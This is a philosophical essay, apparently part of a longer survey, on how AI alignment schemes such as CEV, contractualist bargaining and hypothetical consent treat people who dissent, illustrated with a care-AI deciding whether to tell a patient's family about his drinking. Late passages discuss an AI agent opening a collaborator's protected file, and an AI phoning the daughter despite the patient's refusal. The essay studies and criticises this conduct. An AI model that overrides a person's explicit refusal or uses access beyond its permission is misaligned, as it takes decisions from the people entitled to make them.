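The 2004 rules suggest an answer, since they make it easier to prevent an outcome than to bring one about. If the objection of the 20% counts against the seizure itself, and not only against the AI taking part, the AI would step in to stop it. But the 80% could object to the AI stepping in, and claim that they are the ones preventing an outcome. The designers have to choose what counts as leaving things alone before they can say who is blocking whom. They might choose whatever would happen without the AI, or a world in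 which everyone keeps what they have, and only the second protects the 20%.

Strong feelings don't always protect a minority either. The animals are safe because most people would gain little from hurting them. Arbital also considers a world in which 90% of people, after any reasonable extrapolation, would want to create artificial people and hurt them, and would enjoy their power so much that they outweighed even a strong minority objection. Here the proposed safeguards go further than in 2004:

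1. The AI extrapolates everyone and works out their collective view.
2. It extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, and lets them accept or reject the whole result.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power.
4. The extrapolated contributors accept or reject this second result. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down.

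Someone whose ruthless side had lost its vote could call this unfair. Arbital's answer is that anyone who thinks it acceptable to act without regard for others has no grounds to complain when others treat them the same way. That seems a fair reply to the ruthless, but only the people who built and paid for the AI have a veto. Anyone else who stands to suffer must hope that those people would care.

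People can also disagree about whose wishes should count. Arbital's proposal includes every living human, even infants and people in uncontacted tribes, because it seems unkind to ignore the powerless. The dead and nonhuman animals have no vote, partly because they can't protest or withdraw their support, though the living could choose to include them. A commenter on the page lists alternatives, such as weighting everyone who has ever lived equally or weighting people by their present influence, and doubts that any of them is the obvious choice. Extrapolated voters can't settle this at the start, because someone must first decide whose wishes the AI will extrapolate.

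### Bargaining with people who want to do harm

The Arbital account borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model to let a small group win on the issue it cares about most. Bostrom designed the model for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Delegates for each theory bargain in an imaginary parliament over what the person should do, and they can use much of their influence on one decision. In the CEV version, the delegates represent people.

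Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) explains that the model's delegates bargain as if a lottery would settle the vote, so that a proposal with 1% of the votes would have a 1% chance of winning. No lottery takes place, but the designers want the delegates to imagine one so that majorities have a reason to compromise. Otherwise, a 51% majority could ignore the other 49%.

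The imagined lottery also gives power to anyone who sincerely wants other people to suffer. Suppose 99% of people want a good future, which they value at +1, and value having nothing at 0. The remaining 1% are fanatics who want everyone else to live in a hell that the 99% value at −100. If each side's chance of winning equaled its share of the votes, the 99% would expect 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, which is slightly worse than having nothing. Their delegates would therefore accept almost any deal that ruled out the hell, even one that gave the fanatics the entire future, as long as the 99% valued the outcome at −0.01 or higher.

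The crueller the fanatics' wish, the more they can demand. If the 99% valued the hell at −1,000, the lottery would be worth 0.99 − 10 = −9.01 to them, and they would accept a future about nine times as bad as their preferred one is good. If the 1% wanted something that the others valued at only −1, the lottery would be worth 0.98 to the others, and they would give up almost nothing. These figures are for the worst deal the 99% would accept. They might bargain for a better one, but in every case they make concessions to avoid a lottery that is only hypothetical.

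Cederborg assumes that each delegate represents its person perfectly, so better predictions would not help unless they showed that the fanatics would give up their wish after extrapolation. Bostrom originally applied the model to moral theories, which is safer because few moral theories imply that other theories should suffer. Some people do want others to suffer, for example because they believe that heretics deserve eternal torture.

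In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the objection, calling it "more-than-sufficient reason not to start from random-dictator as a negotiation baseline". "Random dictator" here means the imagined lottery. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV. He did not propose another baseline in the note.

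Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) considers dropping the lottery, but this would again let a solid majority hurt everyone else. If 51% of people mildly preferred to hurt the other 49%, the AI would do so under any rule that always picks an option that wins every one-to-one vote. In ordinary politics, a majority with such a mild preference would give it up to avoid a civil war, but a sufficiently powerful AI could hurt the minority at no risk to the majority. Cederborg also considers allowing only proposals that make nobody worse off. He argues that, among billions of people, anything the AI did would make somebody worse off, as would doing nothing, so the delegates would have no proposals to vote on.

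Another approach is to add up everyone's preferences after putting them on a common scale. Cederborg examines a version that rescales each person's values to have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are. He imagines Bob, who wants exactly one outcome and considers all others equally worthless. If there are a million possible outcomes and Bob values his favourite at 1 and the rest at 0, the standard deviation of his values (the square root of their variance) is about 1/1,000. Rescaling it to 1 makes the gap between his favourite and everything else about 1,000. For someone whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the gap between best and worst is only about 3.5 after rescaling. Bob can therefore outweigh almost 290 such people, even if his favourite outcome is the worst one for all of them. With enough possible outcomes, he can outweigh everybody on Earth. Bob's preference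 is as strong and unmuddled as a preference can be, so a rule that favours such preferences would need other protection against people like him.

Cederborg proposes that the AI count a preference about a particular person, whom he calls Steve, only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of counting it. The fanatics' wish to torture Steve meets neither condition, so their delegates can no longer use it as a threat. The AI would discard this wish even if it knew the wish was sincere, well informed and stable, so it would not have to treat the wish as noise.

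In the 2025 essay, Cederborg generalises this into a requirement that each person have meaningful influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts. He thinks the requirement is necessary for safety but not sufficient, and he argues that no AI could meet it while just doing what a group wants. He imagines a man called Dave who likes to crack his knuckles. Everyone else wants Dave to become a person who doesn't, and nobody has views about autonomy or respecting the group's will. An AI that does what the group wants would change Dave, while one that gives him that influence would leave him alone. Real people often care about autonomy, so the two kinds of AI might act alike more often in practice. But Dave's protection would then depend on other people's goodwill, and Cederborg wants him to be protected even without it.

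Under Cederborg's rule, the care system would ignore respondents who want to expose the patient's drinking because they think drinkers deserve to be shamed. It would still count a nurse who, out of concern for his well-being, wants to tell the family because alcohol could kill him, even if he objects. The rule would protect the patient better from malice than from people who think they know what is good for him. His daughter's wish to know whether he is in danger is about both of them. She would presumably approve of counting it, but he might not, and the rule doesn't specify whose approval the AI needs.

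## Would people still disagree if they were fully informed?

You can call someone's dissent a mistake only if you think she would drop it if she knew more and thought longer. Fred, who wants the diamond but asks for the wrong box, probably would change his request, but someone who thinks a patient's drinking is nobody else's business might not change her mind. Philosophers argued about such cases long before CEV, mostly while trying to work out what makes something good for a person.

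### An adviser who is you, but better informed

People often want things that turn out badly for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. People can also not want things they would enjoy, such as a fruit they have never tasted. Many philosophers have therefore held that what is good for a person depends on what she would want with full information. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick described it as what she would desire if she had a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what having it would be like.

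In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton holds that a person's good is what a fully and vividly informed version of her, free of errors in reasoning, would want her to want in her present situation. What this adviser would want for herself doesn't count, because her needs are different. A fully informed respondent in the care survey would have no use for a leaflet about alcohol and medicine, but she would want her uninformed self to read it.

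In Railton's account, each person's adviser is their own fully informed self, and the advisers don't have to agree. If the patient's adviser wants him to keep his drinking private and the daughter's adviser wants her to find out, both can be right about what is good for the person they advise. A dissenter can still be wrong about her own good, but not merely because other people's informed selves want something different.

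In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argues that a person has a reason to do something only if everyone, once fully rational, would want it done in her circumstances. Fully rational people have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and they deliberate correctly, which includes making their own desires fit together. Smith thought the desires of such people would probably converge. In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999), Sobel points out that if they don't, someone could deliberate perfectly, discover that other perfect deliberators wanted something different, and have to conclude that she had no reason to do what she wanted.

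Smith gives two arguments for this demanding condition. First, people who argue about reasons seem to be discussing the same thing, which they wouldn't be if each meant "a reason for me". Second, if a person's reasons depend on whatever desires she happened to start with, they rest on something arbitrary. Sobel replies to the first argument that two people can argue about whether a patient has a reason to stop drinking, and one of them can be wrong, even if the answer depends entirely on the patient's desires. To the second, he replies that it makes sense to say that liking chocolate ice cream gives him a reason to choose it, even though he could rationally have preferred vanilla.

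### What would everyone have to agree about?

Smith doesn't expect full information to give everyone the same tastes. He prefers beer to wine, but he can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to visit a bar that served good wine. He treats a preference like this as part of a person's circumstances.

This doesn't work for what the philosopher Allan Gibbard calls ideals. Gibbard's dislike of spinach is a taste, because he is willing to eat it if he ever comes to like it, but his opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because he opposes it even in the case where he would want to be cruel. Sobel argues that fully rational people would have to agree about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then share all their ideals. They would have to share even personal ideals that nobody considers a moral duty, such as wanting to dress fashionably even if one stopped caring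 about fashion. In the care survey, one man might want to keep his privacy even if he stopped minding being watched, while another thinks privacy matters only to people who mind, and it is hard to say what fact either of them is missing.

Smith thinks moral argument has tended to produce agreement in the past, so he expects that today's stubborn disputes would also dissolve among fully rational people. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* calls this the Historical Thesis and examines it. The history supports Smith only if the arguments produced the agreement. If one side won because it had more soldiers or ran the schools, its victory is weak evidence of what informed people would think.

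The philosopher Gilbert Harman offered the counterexample of a successful criminal who sees no reason to spare his victims and has made no mistake of fact or logic. Smith replied that the man is intellectually arrogant, since he sticks to his opinion although almost everyone disagrees with him. This reply relies on being outvoted as evidence of error, so it depends on the same conditions as Condorcet's jury theorem. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that Smith's reply fails, and that his condition is stronger than it looks because it requires unanimity. The condition would fail if even one fully rational person still wanted to rob people.

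In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) says that the approach he took thirty years earlier in *The Moral Problem* is a dead end. He still thinks that all reflective agents are subject to the same moral requirements, but he now tries to derive those requirements from what it is to be an agent.

Even the convergence Smith hoped for would leave some conflicts. Suppose two people each want the larger slice of cake. Their desires match in Smith's sense, because each wants "the larger slice for me", but only one of them can have it. *Convergence and the agent's point of view* (2024) examines a related tension in Smith's book, where he also accepts that parents have special reasons to care about their own children. All hundred people in the care survey could agree that patients have reason to guard their privacy and that daughters have reason to worry about their fathers. The patients and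 daughters among them might still vote on opposite sides.

### Comparing lives that nobody can live together

To advise well, the informed self has to know what each option would be like to live through. Several philosophers have argued that no single self could know this. The argument in Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, uses first kisses:

1. To rank all the first kisses a woman might have, her informed self must know what each of them would be like for her.
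2. She can know this only by experiencing them.
3. After one kiss, she can't experience another as someone who has never kissed anyone.
4. So she can't know what all of them would be like, and she can't rank them.

Wiping a woman's memory after each kiss would let her have many first kisses. But she would need the memories back to compare the kisses, and once she remembered a thousand of them, she might find them all trivial.

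Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raises the problem for whole lives. A person might have to choose between a religious life and a secular one, or between the arts and business. Either choice will change her somewhat, and she will come to value much of what her chosen life contains. She would think prayer mattered enormously if she became a nun, but not if she became an executive. An adviser who had somehow lived both lives would be a third person with a third set of values, and the woman making the choice could fairly ask why the adviser's ranking should count as hers.

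The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined a Harvard professor weighing a job offer in Los Angeles, and told him to ask whether he would want the job after "cognitive psychotherapy", in which he would confront the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, David Velleman (1988) objects that the same facts can be presented in many ways, which can move a person differently. The professor could learn about the traffic from a table of average speeds or from two hours of film shot through a windscreen. Both are accurate, and neither is the only correct way to learn about it. The professor could therefore be fully informed in many different ways, and he might take the job after some of them and stay at Harvard after others. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, also argues against Brandt's and Railton's accounts.

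Sobel still considers informed-desire accounts the most plausible theories of well-being available, though he admits that his 2009 defence doesn't remove these objections. The objections are strongest when the choice is between whole ways of life. People can learn whether a medicine reacts with alcohol without having to live a different life. But growing old while a machine watches you and reports on you is closer to Rosati's cases, and a healthy forty-year-old who answers the survey may be unable to imagine what that is like.

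### Why consult an idealised self at all?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks what justifies replacing a person's actual desires with improved ones. In an example that Sobel recounts, he compares desires to a watch, which needs a new battery because there is a correct time and the watch might get it wrong. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, a new battery couldn't make the watch more accurate. Enoch thinks this creates a dilemma for anyone who bases a person's good on her desires. If something is good for her whatever she desires, better information may help her to want it, but then her desires don't make it good. If they do make it good, they can't be mistaken about it, and improving them looks like a way to reach answers the theorist already favoured. Enoch exempts theorists who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value.

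Sobel answers that people can be right or wrong about what an option would be like. A taster rinses her mouth between ice creams so that she tastes the ice cream and not her toothpaste, and nobody has to decide beforehand which flavour ought to win. A desire based on a false belief about an option is, in a sense, a desire for something else. The woman who thought the medicine was safe with alcohol opposed telling the family because she wanted the patient to have privacy at no risk to his life, but that wasn't one of the options. Enoch was unconvinced and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

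Sobel's answer seems to justify correcting the woman, because it supports giving people an accurate picture of what they are choosing. But it gives no reason to make them calmer, kinder or more consistent before consulting them, as CEV might. The philosopher Donald Hubin wouldn't need an idealised self in the woman's case, because he gives authority to what people actually want for its own sake. She already wanted the patient to be safe, and her answer was a bad way to achieve that.

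### The same arguments in a different order

Joe Carlsmith finds the idealising view attractive, but argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that people expect too much of it. They want a person's idealised self to settle which of her conflicting values should win. Knowing all the facts won't settle this if, as Hume thought, you can't learn from facts what to want for its own sake. The person could choose her own method of reflection, but she may be torn about that too, or choose badly. Another option is to use the method her idealised self would endorse, but a brainwashed person might also endorse the brainwashing.

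Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about it may regard its effect as brainwashing, though she knows she would call it insight once she had read the novel. He also worries that the values people end up with might depend on the order in which they learn things.

Suppose an undecided respondent in the care survey hears two arguments. One is that an adult shouldn't have to answer to anybody for what he does at home. The other is that the people who love a drinker suffer from his drinking and deserve a chance to help. On a scale from 0, a firm yes to telling the family, to 10, a firm no, she starts at 5. Each argument moves her three points towards its side while she is undecided, but only one once she leans either way, because she then weighs it against her existing view.

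| Order | Start | After the first argument | After the second | After hearing both again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy, then family | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Family, then privacy | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

She ends up saying no in one case and yes in the other. Both views are stable because the two arguments cancel out each time she hears them both again. In both cases, she has heard everything and believes nothing false.

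On a factual question, a difference like this would reveal at least one mistake. If the odds that the medicine is dangerous start at 1 to 1, and one study triples them while another halves them, they end at 1.5 to 1 whichever study she reads first. But if no independent fact settles how much privacy matters, there is no correct score to check hers against. Averaging her two final scores gives 5, which was her score before she heard anything and isn't the view of either informed version of her. Under Yudkowsky's rules, such a spread would be a reason for the AI to hold back, which avoids choosing for her but leaves open what she wants.

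Now suppose she already objects to telling the family when the survey arrives. One reason to give her objection some weight is that nothing else about her favours either outcome, so if it doesn't count, whoever chooses the order of the arguments chooses her values. But her objection may only reflect which argument she happened to read first in a newspaper last year. And if it settled the matter, she could never discover that it was mistaken.

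If a person's fully informed view would depend on the order in which she learned the facts, a reasonable compromise is to let her choose, by her present view, among the views she could end up with, but not to let her keep an answer she would abandon whatever the order. Carlsmith would leave even more of the decision to her. He thinks of idealised selves as possible advisers, and holds that a person must decide for herself, now, how far to trust any of them.

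### Which objections would survive?

Someone who wants to correct a dissenter can do without Smith's universal convergence if the objection rests on a false belief, as the woman's did, and the dissenter would drop it however she learned the truth. The woman's no was then a mistake by her own standards. Carlsmith adds that idealised selves who disagree about a great deal may still almost all reject some things, such as a life devoted to eating bricks. So path dependence doesn't make every present view as good as any other.

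The best reply is that these successes don't carry over to the other objectors. Suppose ten of the thirty who said no would change their minds if they learned the facts, and so would ten of the seventy who said yes. The count would still be 70 to 30. The makers would have been wrong to treat only the thirty as ignorant, and they would still face thirty people who object. Deliberative polls give some evidence of how often real opinions move like this, but the makers can't assume which way they will move.

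If a person would keep her objection whatever order she learned the facts in, ignorance doesn't explain it, and anyone who overrules her needs another justification, such as a fair vote. If her answer depends on the order, at least one fully informed version of her would still object, so it is false to say that she would drop her objection if only she understood. Conflicts of interest can survive full information even when nobody's values are in doubt. The patient could learn everything his daughter knows about alcohol and understand exactly how frightened she is, and he would still lose his privacy when the system calls her.

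## Can people who refuse be counted as having consented?

The makers of the care AI might admit that the patient said no to the call but claim that he *would* have said yes under better conditions. This is an appeal to hypothetical consent. Actual consent can permit an act that would otherwise be wrong, as when a patient lets a surgeon cut her open. Philosophers have hoped that hypothetical consent could similarly justify medical treatment, government authority and moral rules when nobody has consented.

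Hypothetical consent sometimes replaces actual consent that nobody can obtain. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, describes a woman who arrives unconscious at an emergency room and needs a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need a patient's consent to give one. She can't consent, but she surely would if she were awake.

The political philosopher John Rawls used hypothetical consent to test whether principles are fair. He imagined people choosing their society's principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, moral beliefs or place in society. People who don't know whether they will be patients or daughters can't choose rules to favour themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes the choice as a general agreement among representatives of all adult members of a society.

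The makers of the care AI would be using hypothetical consent to override a person who is present and refuses. This is much harder to defend than the doctor's use of it or the philosopher's, because the unconscious woman has made no decision for the doctor to override, and a philosopher who tests a principle for fairness hasn't yet forced it on anyone.

Counting someone who refuses as having consented seems acceptable in some cases. In an example that Enoch adapts from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to step onto a bridge, not knowing that it is unstable. You know, but you don't speak his language, so you hold him back while he protests. He would thank you if he understood. But once an interpreter arrives, you can explain the danger and let him decide. The makers, by contrast, can already explain everything to the patient, and he may still refuse.

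### Dworkin's objection

In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objects to Rawls that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". He imagines a poker game in which the players discover mid-hand that the deck is one card short. One player wants to throw the hand in. Another refuses because he is about to win, although he would certainly have agreed to this solution before the game. Dworkin denies that this hypothetical agreement binds the player who refuses. Mentioning it is only a way to point out that throwing the hand in is obviously fair, and it gives him no separate reason to accept.

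The reason someone would have agreed also matters. A player might have accepted any rule the others insisted on, just to get into the game. Similarly, a patient might have accepted reports to his family just so he could leave hospital. The fact that he would have given in doesn't show that the reports are fair.

In Dworkin's next example, you don't know on Monday what your painting is worth, and you would sell it for $100. On Tuesday you discover that it is valuable. The fact that you would have agreed on Monday doesn't justify a court in making you sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Dworkin thinks an argument from the veil of ignorance has the same flaw if it is used to bind people who know who they are to a choice they would have made without knowing.

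An unconscious man who would have agreed to a transfusion loses nothing by not being asked. This is true even if he later has a religious conversion and condemns the doctor, because he was already disposed to agree when the doctor made the decision.

### Two replies

Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, argues that Dworkin's objection misses most of what hypothetical consent is for. Most moral duties don't depend on consent. Torture, for example, is wrong even for someone who never agreed not to do it. Hypothetical agreement can therefore show that a person has a reason to follow a rule willingly and, in Stark's view, that a political principle is legitimate.

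Stark agrees with Dworkin that hypothetical consent doesn't justify force. Suppose a man weeds your garden uninvited and demands $25, because you would have agreed to pay that if he had asked. Even if he is right, he can't make you pay. Similarly, Stark says, someone who has every reason to have an operation hasn't had it voluntarily if the surgeons operate against her will. "Only actual consent sanctions coercion", she writes, so governments need a different argument for enforcing principles on people who reject them. Rawls offers one, a natural duty to support just institutions that apply to us. This duty still depends on hypothetical agreement, because Rawls thinks that people behind the veil of ignorance would choose it. But it is more honest to describe dissenters as having a duty they may not have accepted than as having consented.

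Enoch takes up a different part of Dworkin's objection, that hypothetical consent adds no justification of its own. If the unconscious woman would agree because she wants to live, her wish to live seems enough to justify the transfusion. Enoch compares her with an unconscious Christian Scientist who would refuse blood on religious grounds. Survival might be equally good for both, yet it seems to matter that one would agree and the other wouldn't. The doctor also doesn't need to know why the first woman would agree. She might fear death, love her family or want to finish a philosophy paper, and in each case the doctor may go ahead because she would say yes.

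Enoch then compares two conscious patients who refuse a transfusion with equal force. One is afraid of needles and wishes he weren't. The other is a Christian Scientist who identifies with her refusal and would want to go on refusing. Enoch is unsure whether a doctor may override either patient, but he is sure that overriding the Christian Scientist is worse, because it amounts to an assault on her self. Asking what each patient would want if perfectly rational wouldn't reveal this difference, because we can suppose that he would then give up his fear and she would give up her religion.

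In the care survey, one patient might refuse because of an embarrassment he wishes he didn't feel, and another because he has always believed that adults are accountable only to themselves. Enoch's view gives the makers a reason to treat these refusals differently, even if both patients feel equally strongly.

This doesn't mean they may ignore the embarrassed man. Enoch imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass him the salt. He understands the risk, and salt has nothing to do with his deepest commitments, but he insists because it is his dinner. If she still refuses, she infringes on his autonomy. He concludes that autonomy covers both *nonalienation*, which is living by one's deep commitments, and *sovereignty*, which is having the last say over one's own affairs. Hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy the concern for nonalienation but not the concern for sovereignty,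 because what a person would have decided is irrelevant if the decision is his and he has made it.

Enoch thinks sovereignty matters a great deal in politics. A dictator who governed exactly in line with everyone's deep commitments would still be a dictator. Enoch therefore considers it hopeless to base political authority on hypothetical consent.

Neither reply gives the makers grounds to count the patient's refusal as consent. They may have another reason to call his daughter, such as an immediate danger to his life, and that reason may be good enough. But they would then have to justify overriding his refusal, rather than claim that he consented.

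### Whose refusal counts?

Contractualists know that some people will reject almost any rule, and they differ over which refusals can defeat one.

| Philosopher | Whose refusal can defeat a rule | What happens when the patient says no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| John Rawls | Citizens who are "reasonable", meaning willing to cooperate on fair terms that others can accept | His no counts if he is reasonable in this sense |
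| T.M. Scanlon | Anyone whose reason for rejecting the rule is strong enough compared with other people's reasons | Someone has to compare his reason with theirs |
| Gerald Gaus | Anyone who would still have sufficient reason to reject the rule after reasoning fairly well from their own values | His no blocks the rule if his own values support it, even if nobody shares them |

Rawls allows that reasonable people disagree about religion and how to live. His restriction to reasonable citizens is meant to exclude people who want to live on unfair terms, and it can protect a minority. *Justice*, an essay on Rawls, describes a founding group that is two thirds white and one third black, in which the white majority might agree on a society that permanently disadvantages the black minority. A theorist who applies the restriction can dismiss that demand, however many people make it.

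The word "reasonable" can also remove dissenters by definition. Suppose the makers of the care AI call a respondent reasonable if she accepts a fair balance between patients' privacy and families' worries, and then decide that telling the family is the fair balance. The thirty who said no reject that balance, so they count as unreasonable, and the remaining seventy agree unanimously. If the makers had decided that silence was the fair balance, the thirty would have been the unanimous group instead, so the makers would learn nothing from either result.

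*Justice* also describes the idea that principles can be worthy of everyone's assent even when citizens blinded by greed, passion or self-interest withhold it. Greed explains some refusals, such as that of the poker player with the winning hand, but attributing a refusal to greed requires evidence besides the refusal itself.

Stark, in *Hypothetical Consent and Political Legitimacy*, shows that what hypothetical people would consent to depends heavily on how they are described. A common rule in the card game Hearts forbids playing a heart on the first trick, so that the luck of the deal matters less. Stark holds that the rule is reasonable because ideal players, who want a challenging game, would choose it. She admits that someone else might describe the ideal player as a lover of chance. Whether a real player who loves chance counts as ideal then depends on who wrote the description. Stark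 doesn't think this makes the method empty, as long as the description expresses moral ideas we accept, such as the equal standing of persons. That seems right, but it gives a dissenter who rejects the description no reason to accept the result.

Scanlon's test can give a lone objector more power. As Stark quotes him, an act is wrong if it would break any set of rules that "no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. To apply the test, we compare individuals' objections instead of adding them up. In Scanlon's example, Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and is suffering painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. No single viewer's disappointment is as bad as his pain, so the staff should free him, however many people are watching.

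Suppose that reports about drinking would spare seventy relatives one unit of worry each, but would cause one patient fifty units, because his son would throw him out of the house. If we add up the units, the total favours the reports by 70 to 50. Under Scanlon's test, we compare the patient's fifty units with each relative's one unit separately, so his objection is enough to reject the rule.

Refusing without a reason isn't enough to reject a principle, though. According to *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026), Scanlon's reasons for rejection must be personal, individual and generic. A generic reason is one anybody in that position would have, so a patient who can't explain why he minds disclosure may find his objection treated as the ordinary interest in privacy. A daughter who might find her father dead can also object strongly to a rule of silence.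 Someone then has to judge which objection is stronger, and whoever has the weaker one will be told that their rejection was not reasonable.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel wanted to extend Scanlon's test to politics by replacing "unforced general agreement" with "enforced conformity". Stark objects that Scanlon wanted to show what people have reason to do willingly, and that having a reason to do something doesn't entitle a government to make them do it.

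Gaus goes furthest towards letting dissenters block a rule. He holds that a rule has authority only if each person has sufficient reason, by their own standards, to accept it, so a single well-grounded objection can defeat it. The patient and the daughter might block each other's rules, which would leave the care AI with no justified rule to follow. But Gaus also consults improved versions of people, though only modestly improved ones. Enoch makes his complaint about sovereignty against Gaus as well. He thinks it ludicrous to tell a man who protests against a policy that his liberty is safe because he would accept the policy under suitable conditions.

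### What people choose behind a veil

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, proposed applying Rawls's thought experiment to AI by asking what principles people would choose for it if they didn't know who they were or what they believed. Gabriel expects the answer to vary with the kind of AI, just as people would choose different principles for individuals, companies and states.

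Researchers can partly test such predictions by hiding people's positions from them. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer did this with income. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes their experiment with 34 groups of five students. The students first ranked several principles for distributing income. They then saw four income distributions over five classes, with chances of 5%, 10%, 50%, 25% and 10% of being in each class, and ranked the principles again. In four practice rounds, each student chose a principle, drew an income class at random and received $1 for every $10,000 of that income. Finally, each group had to agree unanimously on one principle without knowing which distributions it would apply to, so any student could block an agreement by refusing.

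Rawls predicted that people behind the veil of ignorance would allow inequalities only if they benefited the worst-off. In Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments, most groups of students instead chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, and hardly any chose Rawls's principle. A supporter of Rawls could revise the prediction, or reply that the students weren't behind the right veil because they knew their own appetite for risk and had seen the odds. That reply is fair as a point about Rawls's theory, but if his supporters answer every unwelcome result by making the veil stricter, no real person's choice can count against the prediction.

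In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues ran five studies in which about 2,500 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. Participants who didn't know their own position in the group were more likely than those who did to want the assistant to help the worst-off. They were also more likely to stand by their choice after learning their position, even when they could gain by changing it.

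This suggests that people can make choices behind the veil that they will later live with. It doesn't settle how to treat those who change their minds. They are like Dworkin's seller after he learns what the painting is worth, except that they actually made the earlier choice. Even so, they chose a principle for a game and didn't promise to keep it. A careful researcher would report how many withdrew their support and wouldn't class them as unreasonable.

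NormCoRe adapts Frohlich and Oppenheimer's design to groups of AI agents. Unanimity among the agents might help predict what people would choose, but it would be even further removed from anyone's consent.

### Agreements that an AI imagines

In Levine and colleagues' resource-rational contractualism, an AI puts no more effort into working out an agreement than the decision warrants. One of several methods it can use is "virtual bargaining", a simulated negotiation between the affected people. Another is universalisation, which *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) explains as asking "what if everyone felt at liberty to do that?"

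Levine and colleagues tested whether language models could use such methods. They prepared 240 cases in which an AI agent might break a rule, for example by opening the protected file of a research collaborator it can't contact. In half, breaking the rule would do little harm and benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. In the other half, it would do more harm and benefit only the rule-breaker. The researchers marked breaking the rule as correct when everyone benefited and wrong otherwise.

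They then gave the cases to four models, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini. When told to follow simple rules, the models gave short answers and did poorly on the cases that called for an exception. When told to simulate a negotiation, they matched the labels almost perfectly but wrote the longest answers. When told to choose between these methods based on the stakes and how unusual the case was, they fell in between on effort and accuracy.

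No real file owner took part, so the scores measure agreement with the researchers. The collaborator who can't be reached resembles Enoch's unconscious patient, which gives an AI some excuse for guessing. But Levine and colleagues also describe the imagined owner as consenting to the damage and "thus waiving their property rights". On Dworkin's view, nobody waives a right through an agreement they never made. The researchers also instruct the model to imagine fully informed, rational parties who want to maximise mutual benefit, which leaves out an owner who would refuse for private reasons.

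The wider proposal leaves room for real people. The AI might seek more input from them, or a human committee might accept or reject the simulated bargains. Levine and colleagues treat it as an open question when the system should do this, but they offer a formula for choosing a method:

max over *m* of E[ ∏ Δ*u*ᵢ(*x*ₘ) − *C*(*m*, *x*ₘ) ]

The AI picks the method *m* whose arrangement *x*ₘ has the highest expected product of gains (Δ*u*ᵢ for person *i*), minus the method's cost *C*.

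Suppose the call about the patient's drinking would give his daughter a gain of 4. The AI thinks there is an 80% chance that he would gain 3 from it and a 20% chance that he would lose 5. Multiplying his gain by hers gives calling without asking him an expected value of 0.8 × (4 × 3) + 0.2 × (4 × −5), or 5.6. If the AI asked first, he answered accurately and it called only if he agreed, the expected value would be 9.6 minus any loss from asking. Asking is therefore worthwhile if that loss is less than 4.

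Now the patient says no. If the designers assume his answer is accurate, the AI doesn't call. But suppose they assume that half of the patients who would gain from a call refuse out of embarrassment. Out of 100 patients, 40 would refuse although they would gain, and 20 would refuse because they would lose. A call after a refusal is then worth (40 × 12 − 20 × 20)/60 on average, or about 1.3, so the AI phones the daughter anyway. If the designers assume that only a quarter of those who would gain refuse, the value is (20 × 12 − 20 × 20)/40, or −4, and the AI doesn't call. In both cases the AI treats the refusal as evidence about what the patient would gain, not as a decision it must follow, and the weight of that evidence depends on how much noise the designers assume. To respect what Enoch calls sovereignty, they would need a separate rule that the AI never calls after a refusal.

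*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* brings virtual bargaining closer to Scanlon's contractualism. It treats the imagined negotiation as an exchange of competing reasons, and the test is whether any party would have sufficient reason to reject the proposed rule. Under this test, a patient who tells the AI about his son's temper has added a reason that the simulation lacked, and the AI should run it again. A patient who refuses without giving a reason has added little, and the simulated version of him may already have agreed.

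Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, also want AI systems to follow standards that people with different values have agreed on, instead of a sum of everyone's preferences. They recognise that people may fail to agree, and point out that where an AI system imposes little on others, people then lose only the benefits of cooperating. Residents who can't agree on the music in a shared lounge can go without it, and nobody has to call the objectors unreasonable. The call to the daughter is harder. If she and her father can't agree, the AI must still either phone her or keep quiet, so one of them will have to live with a rule he or she has refused.

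## What does training on human comparisons do with minority answers?

When developers train a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the effect of a dissenting annotator's answer depends on how they process the annotators' answers and on the formula they then use to fit the reward model, which scores replies. They rarely decide how to treat any particular dissenter.

### One score for everybody

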